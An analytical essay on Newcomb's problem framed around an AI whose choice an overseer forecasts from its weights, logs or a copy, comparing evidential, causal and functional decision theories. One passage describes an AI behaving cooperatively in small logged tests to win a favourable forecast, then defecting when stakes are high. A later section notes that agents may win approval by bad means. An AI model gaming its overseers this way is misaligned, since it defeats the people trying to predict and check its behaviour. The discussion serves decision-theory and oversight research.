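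Price models this on the relation between chance and belief. Suppose someone offers you a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 if you bet on heads and win, and $50 if you bet on tails and win. Going by the chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. Then a reliable informant with a crystal ball tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. Now a bet on heads is worth $1 and a bet on tails $49.50. Lewis thought you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he also thought evidence from a crystal ball should overrule the chances. Price thinks Lewis should have let evidence overrule beliefs about causes for the same reason.

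Price acknowledges a difference between the two games. Someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads, whereas two-boxers can tell a one-boxer who won a million dollars that taking both boxes would have paid $1,000 more. Price replies that the two-boxers are wrong, because if the choice causes the forecast, the closed box would probably have been empty if the one-boxer had taken both.

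On Price's account, an accurate forecast is an effect of the choice only if the forecasts would still match choices assigned at random. A seer's forecasts would still match, so the choice counts as a cause, and both theories recommend taking one box. If the forecasts would not match, Price holds that the agent should not treat its choice as evidence about the forecast, and both theories recommend taking two boxes. Price therefore gives the same answer as Neal for an overseer who works from weights and logs.

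It is less clear that Price is entitled to that answer. Price argues that an agent who is still deciding cannot regard its act as correlated with anything it could find out beforehand, because it could use that knowledge to break the correlation. But the AI cannot read the sealed card. It may know only that the overseer has been right about 99% of AIs that chose by reasoning, and would be right about half of those that followed a coin. Price infers that a correlation that holds when an agent deliberates must also hold when it follows a coin, since following a coin is a kind of deliberation. The overseer's record is a counterexample if the correlation holds for AIs that reason but not for those that follow a coin.

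To rule this out, Price could appeal to the view, attributed to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, that agents regard their own acts as uncaused while they deliberate. But an AI that knows someone has read its weights seems to have little reason to regard its choice that way.

### One computation behind the card and the choice

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) both defend taking one box without claiming that the choice physically causes the forecast. If the overseer forecasts by working out what the AI's decision rule will produce, the forecast and the choice both depend on the result of the same computation. Similarly, two calculators working out 7 × 8 will show the same number, although neither influences the other.

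We can see how this changes the sums by going back to the common-cause model, in which the forecast copies C and the choice copies C in 99 runs out of 100. Let C now stand for the output of the AI's decision rule. Functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on C, where CDT intervenes on the choice A:

| Variable set | Set to "one" | Set to "both" |
|---|---|---|
| A, as in CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |
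| C, as in FDT | $1,000,010 | $990 |

When C is "one", the card reads "one box". The extra $10 comes from the one run in 100 in which chance makes the AI take both boxes. FDT recommends taking one box by a wide margin, even though the model has no arrow from A to the forecast.

The coin test cannot decide between Neal and proponents of FDT. When a coin sets A, the forecast still depends on C, so both sides expect the card to match A half the time. They agree about the causal model but disagree about which variable the AI should think of itself as setting.

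FDT's advice also depends on how the overseer forecasts. An overseer who looks only at who trained the AI does not compute what its rule will produce, so FDT seems to offer little reason to take one box. It seems to offer more reason if the overseer's records describe AIs that run the same rule. Groups of people rarely share a decision rule exactly, but copies of one AI model have identical weights. If the records show what exact copies did with the same inputs, the forecast depends on the same computation as the AI's choice, even if the overseer only counted the copies' choices. Neal's version with a single forecast for everybody has a mixed population, so two-boxers can compare themselves with one-boxers. Nobody could make that comparison if every AI were an exact copy that always responded in the same way.

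The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that FDT can tell people to make themselves miserable for nothing. In one example, a man knows that having children would ruin his life. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist, even miserably. So FDT tells him to have children, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that. People who follow CDT do better in his situation. A two-boxer makes much the same argument about money already in a sealed box. A supporter of FDT must either accept the advice about children or explain why the cases differ.

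FDT requires the agent to consider what would happen if a fixed program produced a different output from the same input. Since the program's output is a mathematical fact, the agent must reason as if that fact were different, and Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that they have no general theory of how to do this. If the overseer uses an exact copy of the AI, it seems clear enough that the copy's output would change too. But an overseer may use a model that only roughly resembles the AI, and it is unclear how closely the model must resemble the AI for the card to depend on the same computation.

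### Is the problem well enough specified to have an answer?

John Mackie, in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), concluded that "no conceivable kind of situation" meets all the conditions that people naturally read into the problem. He also thought it idle to ask what someone should do if their character has already fixed the choice, though he softened this for cases where character has not quite fixed it. Neal's group forecaster answers the first objection, at least for modest accuracy. The second is somewhat weaker for AIs, because even if a program fixes what an AI will do, its designers still have to decide which program to write. But the designers are looking for the best rule, which is a different question from how an AI that already has a rule should act.

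Peter Slezak, in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013), argues that the problem is ill-formed because the forecaster stands in for the chooser's own decision, so someone who tries to get the extra $1,000 is trying to outguess themselves. Slezak suggests building a forecaster from electrical signals in the brain that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal objects that nobody can think the problem over in less than half a second. An overseer that reads the AI's weights before the AI starts to deliberate does not face this restriction.

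David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argue in *The Lesson of Newcomb's Paradox* (2011) that the usual description of the problem fits two different games. In one, the forecast matches each choice with a fixed high probability, and in the other, the forecast and the choice are statistically independent. Neal replies that Newcomb's problem is defined by a forecaster with some skill, which independence removes. A forecast can be statistically related to a choice without being its effect, as the group forecaster shows. The CDT case for taking both boxes doesn't need independence either. It needs only that the choice does not influence the forecast.

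### An overseer that runs a copy of the AI

Neal believes that a forecaster could reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99% with people only by simulating their thoughts in detail, which is far beyond present technology and may be impossible. With an AI, an overseer can simply run a copy on a faster machine. The copy's choice is then an ordinary forward cause of the forecast. Neal uses this to argue that even a follower of CDT should take one box:

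1. The overseer runs a copy, and the copy's choice determines what goes in the closed box.
2. The chooser cannot tell whether it is the copy or the original, and gives each a probability of one half.
3. Whichever it is, it wants the original to end up with as much money as possible.
4. If it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. If it is the copy, taking one box adds $1,000,000 to what the original will find.
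5. Taking one box therefore gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 in expectation.

The calculation does not require backward causation, and the result is the same whatever R is. EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 × R, because it treats the choice as evidence about the other chooser's choice as well.

Neal developed the argument for people and left open whether it carries over to AIs. The assumption that the chooser is unsure whether it is the original or the copy needs checking. If s is the probability of being the copy, taking one box is better when s × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − s) × $1,000, which holds whenever s is greater than 1 in 1,001. But an AI with a trustworthy clock, or a connection that only the original has, might be certain that it is the original, and CDT would then recommend taking both boxes. An overseer who wants an accurate forecast has a reason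 to keep the AI uncertain by giving the original and the copy identical inputs, because a copy that could tell what it was might take one box while the original took both.

Neal finds it bizarre that a simulated person would not care what happens to someone with nearly identical thoughts. Whether a simulated AI has reason to care about the original depends on its goal. An AI whose goal is to increase the balance of a particular bank account has the same goal when it runs as a copy. If its goal is instead a reward that only the current run can receive, the copy gains nothing by filling the original's box. The chooser should then decide as if it were the original, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

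Neal also assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious. Otherwise, people could infer from being conscious that they were not simulations. An AI is unlikely to be able to tell this way, because the original and the copy are the same program on similar machines, so probably both are conscious or neither is. Neal asks whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one. If they count as one chooser, the case for taking one box is stronger, because a single choice then determines both what is in the box and what the chooser takes, so taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000.

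Many AIs choose partly at random, so an overseer might run several copies and forecast the majority's choice. Neal considers three copies, each as likely as the original to take one box. The best probability of taking one box is about 0.99983, which earns an average of eight cents more than always taking one box. The gain is trivial, but it shows that the argument does not depend on treating the original and its copies as a single chooser who must always do the same thing.

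None of this applies to an overseer who forecasts without running a copy. A statistical tool that forecasts from an AI's weights may be right 99% of the time, but it does not deliberate about boxes, so an AI that knows how the overseer works cannot suspect that it is the tool. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, even though it recommends taking one box when the forecast is equally accurate and the AI might be a copy.

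Even when the overseer bases the forecast on a copy of the AI, the original's choice does not cause the forecast. If an outside coin sets the original's choice after the overseer has sealed the card, the card matches that choice half the time. If the coin sets the copy's choice instead, the card matches the coin every time.

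## Can the forecast be intervened on, and what changes if it is?

Anyone with access to the card can change it without affecting the AI's choice, as easily as an outside coin can set the choice without affecting the card. But the card comes late in a causal chain. The AI's decision rule leaves traces in its weights and logs, the overseer applies some method to this evidence and writes the result on the card, and the card determines what goes in the closed box. The decision rule also causes the choice by a separate path. The effect of interfering with the forecast depends on which part of this chain someone replaces.

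### Four targets

Suppose the AI knows nothing about the interference.

| What someone replaces | Arrow cut | Does the choice change? | Does the money change? | Is the card still a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded forecast | Evidence to card | No | Yes, if the new entry is different | No |
| The evidence | Decision rule to evidence | No | Yes, if it leads to a different forecast | Not of this AI |
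| The overseer's method | None, unless the new method ignores the evidence | No | Yes, where the two methods disagree | Yes, if the new method has some skill |
| The AI's decision rule, before the examination | Training to decision rule | Yes, if the new rule chooses differently | Yes, by nearly $1,000,000 | Yes |
| The AI's decision rule, after the examination | Old rule to choice | Yes, if the new rule chooses differently | Yes, by at most $1,000 | Only of the old rule |

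A card is a forecast only if someone could learn from it what the AI will do. Suppose half of all AIs take one box and R is 0.99. An auditor who opens an untouched card and reads "one box" can be 99% sure that the AI will take one box. If the auditor knows that a clerk wrote those words without looking at the AI, the auditor's probability that the AI will take one box stays at 50%.

When someone replaces the evidence, the overseer forecasts honestly but from evidence about the wrong AI. Suppose that 80% of AIs take both boxes, that 80% of forecasts are "both boxes", and that someone shuffles the logs so that each AI's logs are filed under another's name. The forecasts will be right about 80% of the AIs that take both boxes and 20% of those that take one, because "both boxes" is forecast equally often for each group. An AI's choice is therefore no evidence about its forecast, even though the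 forecasts are right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time overall, which can look like skill.

An AI might also manipulate the evidence used to forecast its choice. If it took one box in every small test that went into its logs, it could get a forecast of "one box" and then take both boxes when a million dollars was at stake. Neal excludes this by stipulating that participants have no motive to influence later forecasts, which probably means that each can take part only once. An AI with a long record of similar choices does not meet that condition. Neal also requires that the examination leave the participant's thinking essentially unchanged. An examination that retrained the AI would intervene on its decision rule.

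A new forecasting method usually changes how the forecast depends on the evidence without cutting the arrow from the evidence to the forecast. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, call an intervention on an ordinary variable "hard" if it sets the variable to a fixed value and "soft" if it changes the variable's dependence on its causes in any other way. A soft intervention may also add an arrow, for instance if the overseer starts to consult user reports as well as the logs.

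### Overwriting a sealed card

Suppose a clerk swaps the sealed card for one that reads "one box" before the overseer fills the box. The AI's choice stays the same. If the AI takes both boxes, it collects $1,001,000 instead of the $1,000 it would have collected after an accurate forecast. If it takes one box, it collects $1,000,000, as it probably would have without the swap. Swapping the card after the overseer fills the box would change only the record.

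If the clerk does this to every card, average winnings rise from $990,000 to $1,000,000 for AIs that take one box and from $11,000 to $1,001,000 for AIs that take both. Two-boxers are then richer. One-boxers are richer in the ordinary problem only because of the link that the clerk has broken.

The clerk could instead replace only some of the cards, and let a fair coin decide what the new ones say. Let e be the share of cards replaced, and suppose that the AI knows e but not whether its own card is one of them. An original card matches the choice with probability R, and a replacement matches it half the time. The accuracy of the whole stack is therefore

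(1 − e)R + e/2.

EDT recommends one-boxing when this is above 0.5005, which means when e is below (R − 0.5005) / (R − 0.5). For R = 0.99, the limit is 0.4895 / 0.49, or about 99.9%.

| Share of cards replaced | Accuracy | Expected payoff under EDT, one box | Expected payoff under EDT, both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | 0.745 | $745,000 | $256,000 |
| 90% | 0.549 | $549,000 | $452,000 |
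| 99% | 0.5049 | $504,900 | $496,100 |
| 99.9% | 0.50049 | $500,490 | $500,510 |

An AI that follows EDT will thus leave $1,000 behind even when 998 cards in every 1,000 are the result of a coin toss. Under EDT, choosing one box raises the chance of a million by 98 percentage points if the card is an original, which is worth $980,000 on average. Only 2 cards in 1,000 are originals, so the expected gain is 0.002 × $980,000 = $1,960, which is still more than $1,000. The limit is lower for smaller prizes. If the closed box could hold only $10,000, the AI would switch to both boxes once the clerk had replaced about 90% of the cards. CDT recommends both boxes in all of these cases.

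The arithmetic is the same if the overseer tosses the coin as part of its own method. A stack in which half the entries came from a coin is still 74.5% accurate about the AIs' choices. Neal regards it as uncontroversial that a predictor may randomise, and his group forecaster does so. It does matter whether the AI can tell which entries are random, because if it could, EDT would recommend taking both boxes whenever its own card was one of them.

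### Decision rules and methods as variables

The simple causal model of the overseer and the AI has a variable for the forecast but none for the method that produces it. MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised* causal graphs, which include both. Each ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, whose value determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of the choice is the AI's decision rule, and the mechanism of the forecast is whatever disposes the overseer to predict one choice or the other for this AI.

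Newcomb's problem then has these arrows:

- from the decision rule to the choice
- from the decision rule to the forecast's mechanism
- from the forecast's mechanism to the forecast
- from the choice and the forecast to the money

The graph has no arrow between the choice and the forecast, and it no longer needs a separate variable for the AI's predisposition. The arrow from the decision rule to the forecast's mechanism represents the whole examination. Shuffling the logs removes that arrow, and overwriting the card removes the arrow from the mechanism to the forecast.

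In this graph, EDT conditions on the choice, which gives evidence about the decision rule and, through it, about the mechanism, the forecast and the money. CDT intervenes on the choice, which cuts the arrow from the decision rule, so the choice no longer gives that evidence. FDT intervenes on the decision rule, which affects the money through both the choice and the forecast.

MacDermott and colleagues also describe a variant they call updateless CDT, which keeps the ordinary notion of causation but intervenes on the decision rule instead of the choice. It recommends taking one box, so an agent can care only about causal effects and still take one box if it evaluates rules instead of acts. But the AI deliberates after the examination, when a physical change to its rule could no longer affect the card. Updateless CDT assesses an intervention that someone could have made before the examination,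 and a two-boxer can reasonably ask why the AI should base its choice on the effects of an intervention that it is now too late to make.

FDT has an answer, but it depends on a different notion of causation. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that have identical source code and play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Intervening on one agent's policy could mean altering the physical result of compiling its own code, which leaves its twin's policy unchanged, or changing how that code compiles wherever it exists, which changes the twin's policy too. Updateless CDT uses the first, physical notion and betrays its twin, whereas FDT uses the second, logical notion and cooperates. Similarly, if the overseer forecasts by running a copy of the AI, a physical change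 to the original after copying doesn't affect the copy, but a logical change alters both.

An agent also needs different evidence to apply each theory. For EDT, it only has to observe what similar agents chose and what they received. For CDT, it needs results from agents with randomly assigned acts, as in the coin test, and for updateless CDT, from agents with randomly assigned decision rules. Assigning decision rules to people would be hard, but a developer could program one rule into 100 AIs and another into 100 more, and have the overseer examine all 200. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what follows from a logical intervention.

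Intervening on the choice does not always give the advice that causal decision theorists want. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* gives an example in which an agent has evidence about how its choice will turn out. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door, and you see in an infallible crystal ball that your door will be down tomorrow. If you kick it down yourself, that explains what you saw, and the probability that the burglar will pick your house falls to 1 in 1,000. The probability falls even if you treat the kick as an intervention, although the kick has no influence on the burglar. Stern's remedy is to treat the fallen door as an intervention as well, as if something unconnected with you or the burglar had brought it down. The kick is then no evidence about the burglary. Stern leaves open whether causal decision theory's advice not to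 kick is right.

### Interventions that the AI knows about

The AI's choice stayed the same in the first three rows of the table of targets only because nobody told the AI about the interventions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), on which Mishra and colleagues build, separates interventions made after the agents have settled on their decision rules from those made before. It represents the later kind as changes to ordinary variables and the earlier kind as changes to mechanisms, so that the effects of earlier interventions can spread through the way agents choose their rules. Mishra and colleagues allow for cases in between, where each agent knows about some interventions and not others.

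If the clerk writes "one box" on the card, an AI that follows EDT and does not know about the clerk takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If it does know, its choice is no longer evidence about the card, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An AI that follows CDT takes both boxes in either case. If the overseer finds out in time, it can write a new card before filling the box, so the clerk's card does not affect what goes in.

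Announcing a change of method can also alter choices by changing how accurate people believe the forecaster to be. Neal's forecaster needs data on how people choose when they believe it has accuracy R, but it cannot reach that accuracy until it has the data, so it must start by deceiving people. It tells a first group that its accuracy is, say, 0.7, records their choices, and works out how accurately it could have predicted them. If that accuracy is only 0.65, it tells a new group 0.65 and repeats the process, because people may choose differently when they hear a different figure. Neal grants that the figure might keep falling until it reached 0.5, but thinks this unlikely, since less faith in the forecaster might make people take both boxes more often without making them harder to predict.

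Sometimes an intervention works only because another party knows about it. Mishra and colleagues describe a game in which one of the first player's two acts is better whatever the second player does. When both play sensibly, the first player gets 2. If the first player commits to the apparently worse act and the second player learns of this, the second player responds differently and the first player gets 3. Mishra and colleagues model the commitment as an intervention on the first player's decision rule. Similarly, it is worth committing to taking one box if the overseer will see the commitment.

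The commitment therefore has to come before the examination. In the common-cause model, the expected payoffs are:

| New decision rule | Installed before the examination | Installed after the examination |
|---|---|---|
| "One box" | $1,000,010 | $500,010 |
| "Both boxes" | $990 | $500,990 |

The right-hand column assumes that half of the cards already say "one box". An AI that follows CDT and can rewrite its own rule should thus choose "one box" if the overseer has not yet examined it, and "both boxes" if the overseer has. A comment on the LessWrong post *can you control the past* makes this point about the theory that such an AI would adopt, which some people call Son-of-CDT. An AI that follows the new theory takes one box only if the predictor examined it after the change, and still ignores correlations from before the change.

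### Imposing one decision theory on everyone

A developer who decides how thousands of AIs will reason is in a different position from any one of them. Sjölander proposes to judge decision theories from roughly the developer's position, by the average utility that a population would get if a policy-maker, through education or regulation, made everyone in it follow a given theory. The policy-maker would be intervening on a variable for the agent's decision theory.

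His model of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from that variable to the forecast. The predictor may use facts that the theory does not influence, such as age and schooling, or signs that the theory does influence, such as eye movements or brain activity. An AI's weights would be among the things the theory influences.

Sjölander compares CDT and EDT with his own theory, *personal decision theory*. He defines CDT as choosing the act that would have the best results on average if everyone in the population did it. Personal decision theory tells each agent to choose the act that would be best for that agent. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and the other 40% not smoking, and a person's utility is 1 if they do what suits them and 0 otherwise. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and average utility is 0.6, compared with 1 if everyone follows personal decision theory.

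He proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory under two assumptions:

1. Agents have correct beliefs about whatever their own theory tells them to maximise.
2. An agent's decision theory affects its utility only through the act it chooses.

Under the same assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that has everyone choose the same act, and that includes EDT.

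The result depends largely on the first assumption. A follower of CDT needs correct beliefs only about averages, whereas a follower of personal decision theory must know exactly how each act would turn out in its own case. In Newcomb's problem, it would have to know whether the closed box was full. Agents with this knowledge unsurprisingly do better, and the result gives little guidance to an agent that lacks it.

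Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, as Sjölander points out. If the overseer can detect an AI's decision theory, the theory affects the money through the forecast as well as through the choice, and the proof no longer applies. CDT and personal decision theory both recommend two boxes, and EDT recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they recommend the same act. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "both boxes" forecast rises when the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. The population then does better under CDT if

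Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

This resembles the condition under which EDT recommends two boxes, except that Δ is the difference an intervention produces, while EDT uses the difference observed among AIs that nobody has interfered with. Among those AIs, a forecast of "both boxes" is more common for those that take both boxes than for those that take one, and the difference is 2R − 1. EDT recommends two boxes if that difference is below 0.001, which means R is below 0.5005.

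The observed difference can be far from Δ. Neal's group forecaster is 77% accurate, so the observed difference is 0.54. If an overseer sorts AIs by who trained them and relies on old records, imposing a new decision theory does not change any AI's group, so Δ is zero and the population earns $1,000 more per AI under CDT. If the overseer instead reads the decision theory from the weights, and is right 99% of the time whichever theory the developer installs, Δ is 0.98 and the population earns $979,000 more per AI under EDT. The group forecaster's predictions would eventually adjust if it kept collecting records, since the new records would show that every group had started to choose differently.

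Sjölander also considers theories that tell agents to choose at random. The best probability of taking both boxes depends on how fast the risk of a "both boxes" forecast grows as that probability rises. Neal mentions Scott Aaronson's version of the problem, in which the predictor puts the million in the box with probability equal to the agent's probability of taking one box. Each extra percentage point of two-boxing then costs $10,000 and gains $10, so always taking one box is best. If the overseer instead forecasts whichever act is more likely, a population of AIs that took both boxes 49% of the time would always find the million and would earn an average of $1,000,490.

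Most two-boxers could accept all of this, because Sjölander's measure is a guide to which theory a developer should install, not to what an AI should do once the card is sealed. The developer could estimate Δ from the experiment with 200 AIs.

### When someone else scores the choice

Even a developer who has settled on a decision theory may not get an AI that acts on it. Many AIs learn by reinforcement, and so come to choose whatever earns a high score. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, models such a system as an approval-directed agent, an idea he takes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The agent aims at the score that an overseer gives it for each act, rather than at any result in the world. This overseer is called the scorer here, because it need not be the one that writes the forecast.

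Suppose the scorer gives each act a score equal to the money it expects the act to have earned. The agent then uses one decision theory to choose the act with the highest expected score. The scorer uses a second to estimate the money, either by conditioning on the act, as in EDT, or by treating the act as an intervention, as in CDT.

Oesterheld shows that what the scorer can see determines whether the agent's choice depends on its own decision theory or the scorer's. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the scorer sees how much money the agent has made. The scorer then learns nothing more from the act, so the score is the money and the scorer's decision theory makes no difference. The agent faces the ordinary problem with points instead of dollars, and takes one box if it follows EDT and both if it follows CDT.

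In the other version, the scorer sees only the act, not the money. With R = 0.99, a scorer that uses EDT gives 990,000 points for one box and 11,000 for both. Because the act alone causes the score, an agent that follows CDT wants to take one box just as much as an agent that follows EDT. If the scorer uses CDT and puts the chance that the closed box is full at 50%, it gives 500,000 points for one box and 501,000 for both, and either agent takes both.

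| Agent's theory | Scorer sees the money | Scorer sees only the act and uses EDT | Scorer sees only the act and uses CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| CDT | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |

After the AI has taken both boxes, even a scorer that believes in CDT agrees that the closed box is probably empty, so its honest estimate of the AI's winnings is $11,000. But if the scorer gives honest estimates, the AI will learn to take one box. To teach it to take both, the scorer has to give scores that it knows are poor estimates of the winnings.

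Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the scorer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices should have the scorer rate each act before it learns anything new about the results. This makes the score less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If the scorer looks at both the act and the results, designers need to make sure that the scorer and the agent use the same theory. One advantage of relying on the scorer's theory is that people can still change their minds about which theory to use. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* warns that an AI built with a bad decision theory may be unable to correct it.

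The analysis covers a single choice by an agent that already understands its situation, and Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory real learning algorithms follow. Outside thought experiments, training methods can also score acts before their results are in. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner described one such method, called MONA, in which an approval score judges the long-term effects of an intermediate step. He said the method is meant to prevent bad behaviour that takes several steps, but that an agent could still try to win approval by bad means within one step.

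The clerk would also affect the two kinds of scorer differently. If the clerk secretly wrote "one box" on every card, a scorer that used the actual payout would give 1,001,000 points for taking both boxes and 1,000,000 for taking one, and an AI trained on those scores would learn to take both. A scorer that used EDT and had information only about the act, not the clerk, would still give 990,000 points for one box and 11,000 for both. An AI trained on those scores would keep taking one box, even though every closed box was now full.

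## What happens if the AI learns the forecast before it chooses?

The clerk changes the card but never shows it to the AI. Suppose instead that nobody touches the card, but after the overseer has sealed the closed box, someone looks inside and tells the AI what is there. The AI then knows the forecast, because the million is there only if the forecast was "one box".

### Schlesinger's observer

George Schlesinger imagines a well-wisher who can see into the closed box and advises taking both boxes whatever it holds. If the well-wisher instead told an AI what the box holds, the AI would learn the forecast and could bilk it. The AI could take both boxes if the closed box is full and only the closed box if it is empty, so the overseer's forecast would be wrong either way.

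According to Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*, Schlesinger held that the agent should take both boxes because voluntary choices are inherently unpredictable. The observer's report supports only a weaker claim, that an overseer cannot forecast the choice of a contrarian AI that hears the forecast. Anyone else who knows the contrarian rule and hears the same report can predict the AI's choice every time, as long as they keep their own prediction from the AI.

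If the observer says nothing, the AI's problem stays the same. Looking into a box does not change what is in it, so the overseer's accuracy is still R and the EDT and CDT calculations still hold. This is true only if the observer would stay silent whatever the box contains. If the AI knows that the observer would have groaned at an empty box, it can infer from silence that the box is full.

An observer who sees that the box is full could still bilk the forecast, without telling the AI, by switching it off before it chooses. If the observer does nothing, the case is the same as if the forecast were on a sealed card.

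Two-boxers have another use for the silent observer. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, describes a choice between two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always hold the same amount. Each holds $100 if a reliable predictor forecast Lefty, and $10 if it forecast Righty. Under EDT, Lefty is worth $100 and Righty $10, so an agent following EDT would pay up to $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty. A friend who can see into the boxes would think this a waste of money, whether each box held $100 or $10. Gallow recommends imagining such a friend whenever an agent controls what it should believe about something but knows it does not control the thing itself.

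A supporter of EDT can agree with everything the friend thinks, since the choice gives no evidence about the contents to someone who has already seen them. The disagreement is about whether an agent who has not looked should choose as if it had. The friend's view also can't show that the choice has no influence on the contents, which Gallow stipulates. If the choice did influence the contents, a friend who saw $100 and watched the agent take Lefty should think that the boxes would probably have held less if the agent had taken Righty.

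### Four rules for an AI that can see inside

In the transparent version, the AI sees for itself whether the box is full before it chooses. Its decision rule must give one response to a full box and one to an empty box, so there are four possible rules. The outcome of each rule depends on exactly what the overseer forecasts. The middle columns of this table assume that the overseer is never wrong.

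| The AI's rule | Overseer fills the box if it forecasts one-boxing | Overseer fills the box if it forecasts one-boxing *on seeing a full box* | Average payoff if the forecast about a full box is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one | Full; $1,000,000 | Full; $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take one if full, both if empty (obedient) | Either full, with $1,000,000, or empty, with $1,000 | Full; $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
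| Take both if full, one if empty (contrarian) | No consistent outcome | Empty; $0 | $10,010 |
| Always take both | Empty; $1,000 | Empty; $1,000 | $11,000 |

Suppose the overseer tries to forecast what the AI will actually do. If the AI is a contrarian, the forecast will be wrong whether or not the overseer fills the box. The overseer has made an ordinary mistake, but the problem as described has no consistent outcome because it includes an accurate forecast. The equation A := 1 − F produced the same contradiction, with the card in place of the box.

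The obedient AI has the opposite problem, because the overseer's forecast is right whether or not the overseer fills the box. The AI wins $999,000 more if the box is full, but nothing about the AI determines whether it is.

### Forecasting a response instead of a choice

MacDermott and colleagues avoid both difficulties by changing the question the overseer answers. Their predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box on seeing that the box is full. Gary Drescher and then Yudkowsky and Soares had already used this device. MacDermott and colleagues explain that it works because an accurate forecast should depend on the agent's decision rule, not on its decision.

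Their mechanised causal graphs show the order of dependence. The AI has its decision rule before the overseer examines it, and the rule already includes a response to a full box. The overseer forecasts that response and fills the box or leaves it empty. The AI then looks and applies the rule. No step depends on a later one, so every rule has exactly one outcome. For example, the overseer forecasts that a contrarian would take both boxes on seeing a full one, so it leaves the box empty. The contrarian sees this, takes only the empty box, and gets nothing.

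MacDermott and colleagues add that the original difficulty is not fundamentally about causation. Suppose someone claims only that the box is full in 99% of runs where the AI takes one box, and empty in 99% of runs where it takes both. This claim is about frequencies, not causes, and a contrarian AI still makes it false.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham stipulated that agents may not follow contrarian rules. This ban removes the rule that has no outcome consistent with the forecast, but the obedient rule still has two. The ban also excludes an AI that any developer could build in a few minutes, and an overseer who might encounter one would want to know what to do.

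The ban has the advantage that the overseer still forecasts what the AI will do. Under the repair, the overseer forecasts that the contrarian would take both boxes if it saw a full box, so the box is left empty and the contrarian takes only one. An auditor comparing the forecast with the act would count a mistake, although the overseer was right about how the AI would respond to a full box. Only runs with a full box can test such a forecast directly, and there are none for AIs that the overseer expects to take both. A forecast about a person might therefore never be tested, but the overseer can test one about an AI by showing a full box to a copy.

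The repair gives every rule one outcome, but the AI can't tell which rule pays best unless it knows which response the overseer forecasts. Suppose the overseer fills the box if it forecasts that the AI would one-box on seeing an *empty* box. The contrarian then finds the million and takes both boxes, for $1,001,000, while the obedient AI finds an empty box and collects $1,000.

The last column of the table returns to forecasts about a full box, which are now right 99% of the time. For the obedient AI, the sum is

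0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

It earns $10 more on average than an AI that always takes one box, because it takes the $1,000 when the overseer wrongly leaves the box empty. An AI that always takes both earns an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

In the transparent version, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, because an AI that can see the million learns nothing more about it by choosing. AIs that follow either theory average $11,000. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, either AI would want to commit in advance to taking only the opaque box whenever it sees that box full, because this would raise its average to $990,010. An AI that follows FDT chooses the obedient rule without committing in advance.

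If the overseer makes its forecast by showing a full box to a copy of the AI, CDT can recommend the obedient rule too. An AI that sees a full box may be the copy. Suppose it cares about the original's winnings. If it is the copy, taking one box gains the original at least $999,000, and if it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. So taking one box is better if the AI thinks the chance that it is the copy is more than 1 in 1,000. An AI that sees an empty box knows it is the original, because the overseer shows copies only full boxes, so it takes both boxes.

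### Announcing a probability

An overseer might try to forecast a contrarian AI's choice by announcing a probability instead of a definite action. Suppose it tells the AI, "You will take one box with probability q." Let r(q) be the probability that the AI takes one box after hearing this. The announcement is accurate only if r(q) = q.

Suppose that an AI takes one box 80% of the time when it hears no forecast, but that higher forecasts make it less likely to do so. Let its probability of taking one box after hearing forecast q be r(q) = 0.9 − 0.6q. If the overseer announces the observed 80%, the announcement lowers the probability to 42%, which makes the forecast wrong. The overseer can find an accurate forecast by setting q = 0.9 − 0.6q, which gives q = 0.5625, so an AI that hears 56.25% takes one box 56.25% of the time.

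If the response r is continuous, some announcement q is accurate, meaning that r(q) = q. The difference r(q) − q is at least 0 when q = 0, because r(0) is at least 0, and at most 0 when q = 1, because r(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal 0 for some q from 0 to 1, inclusive.

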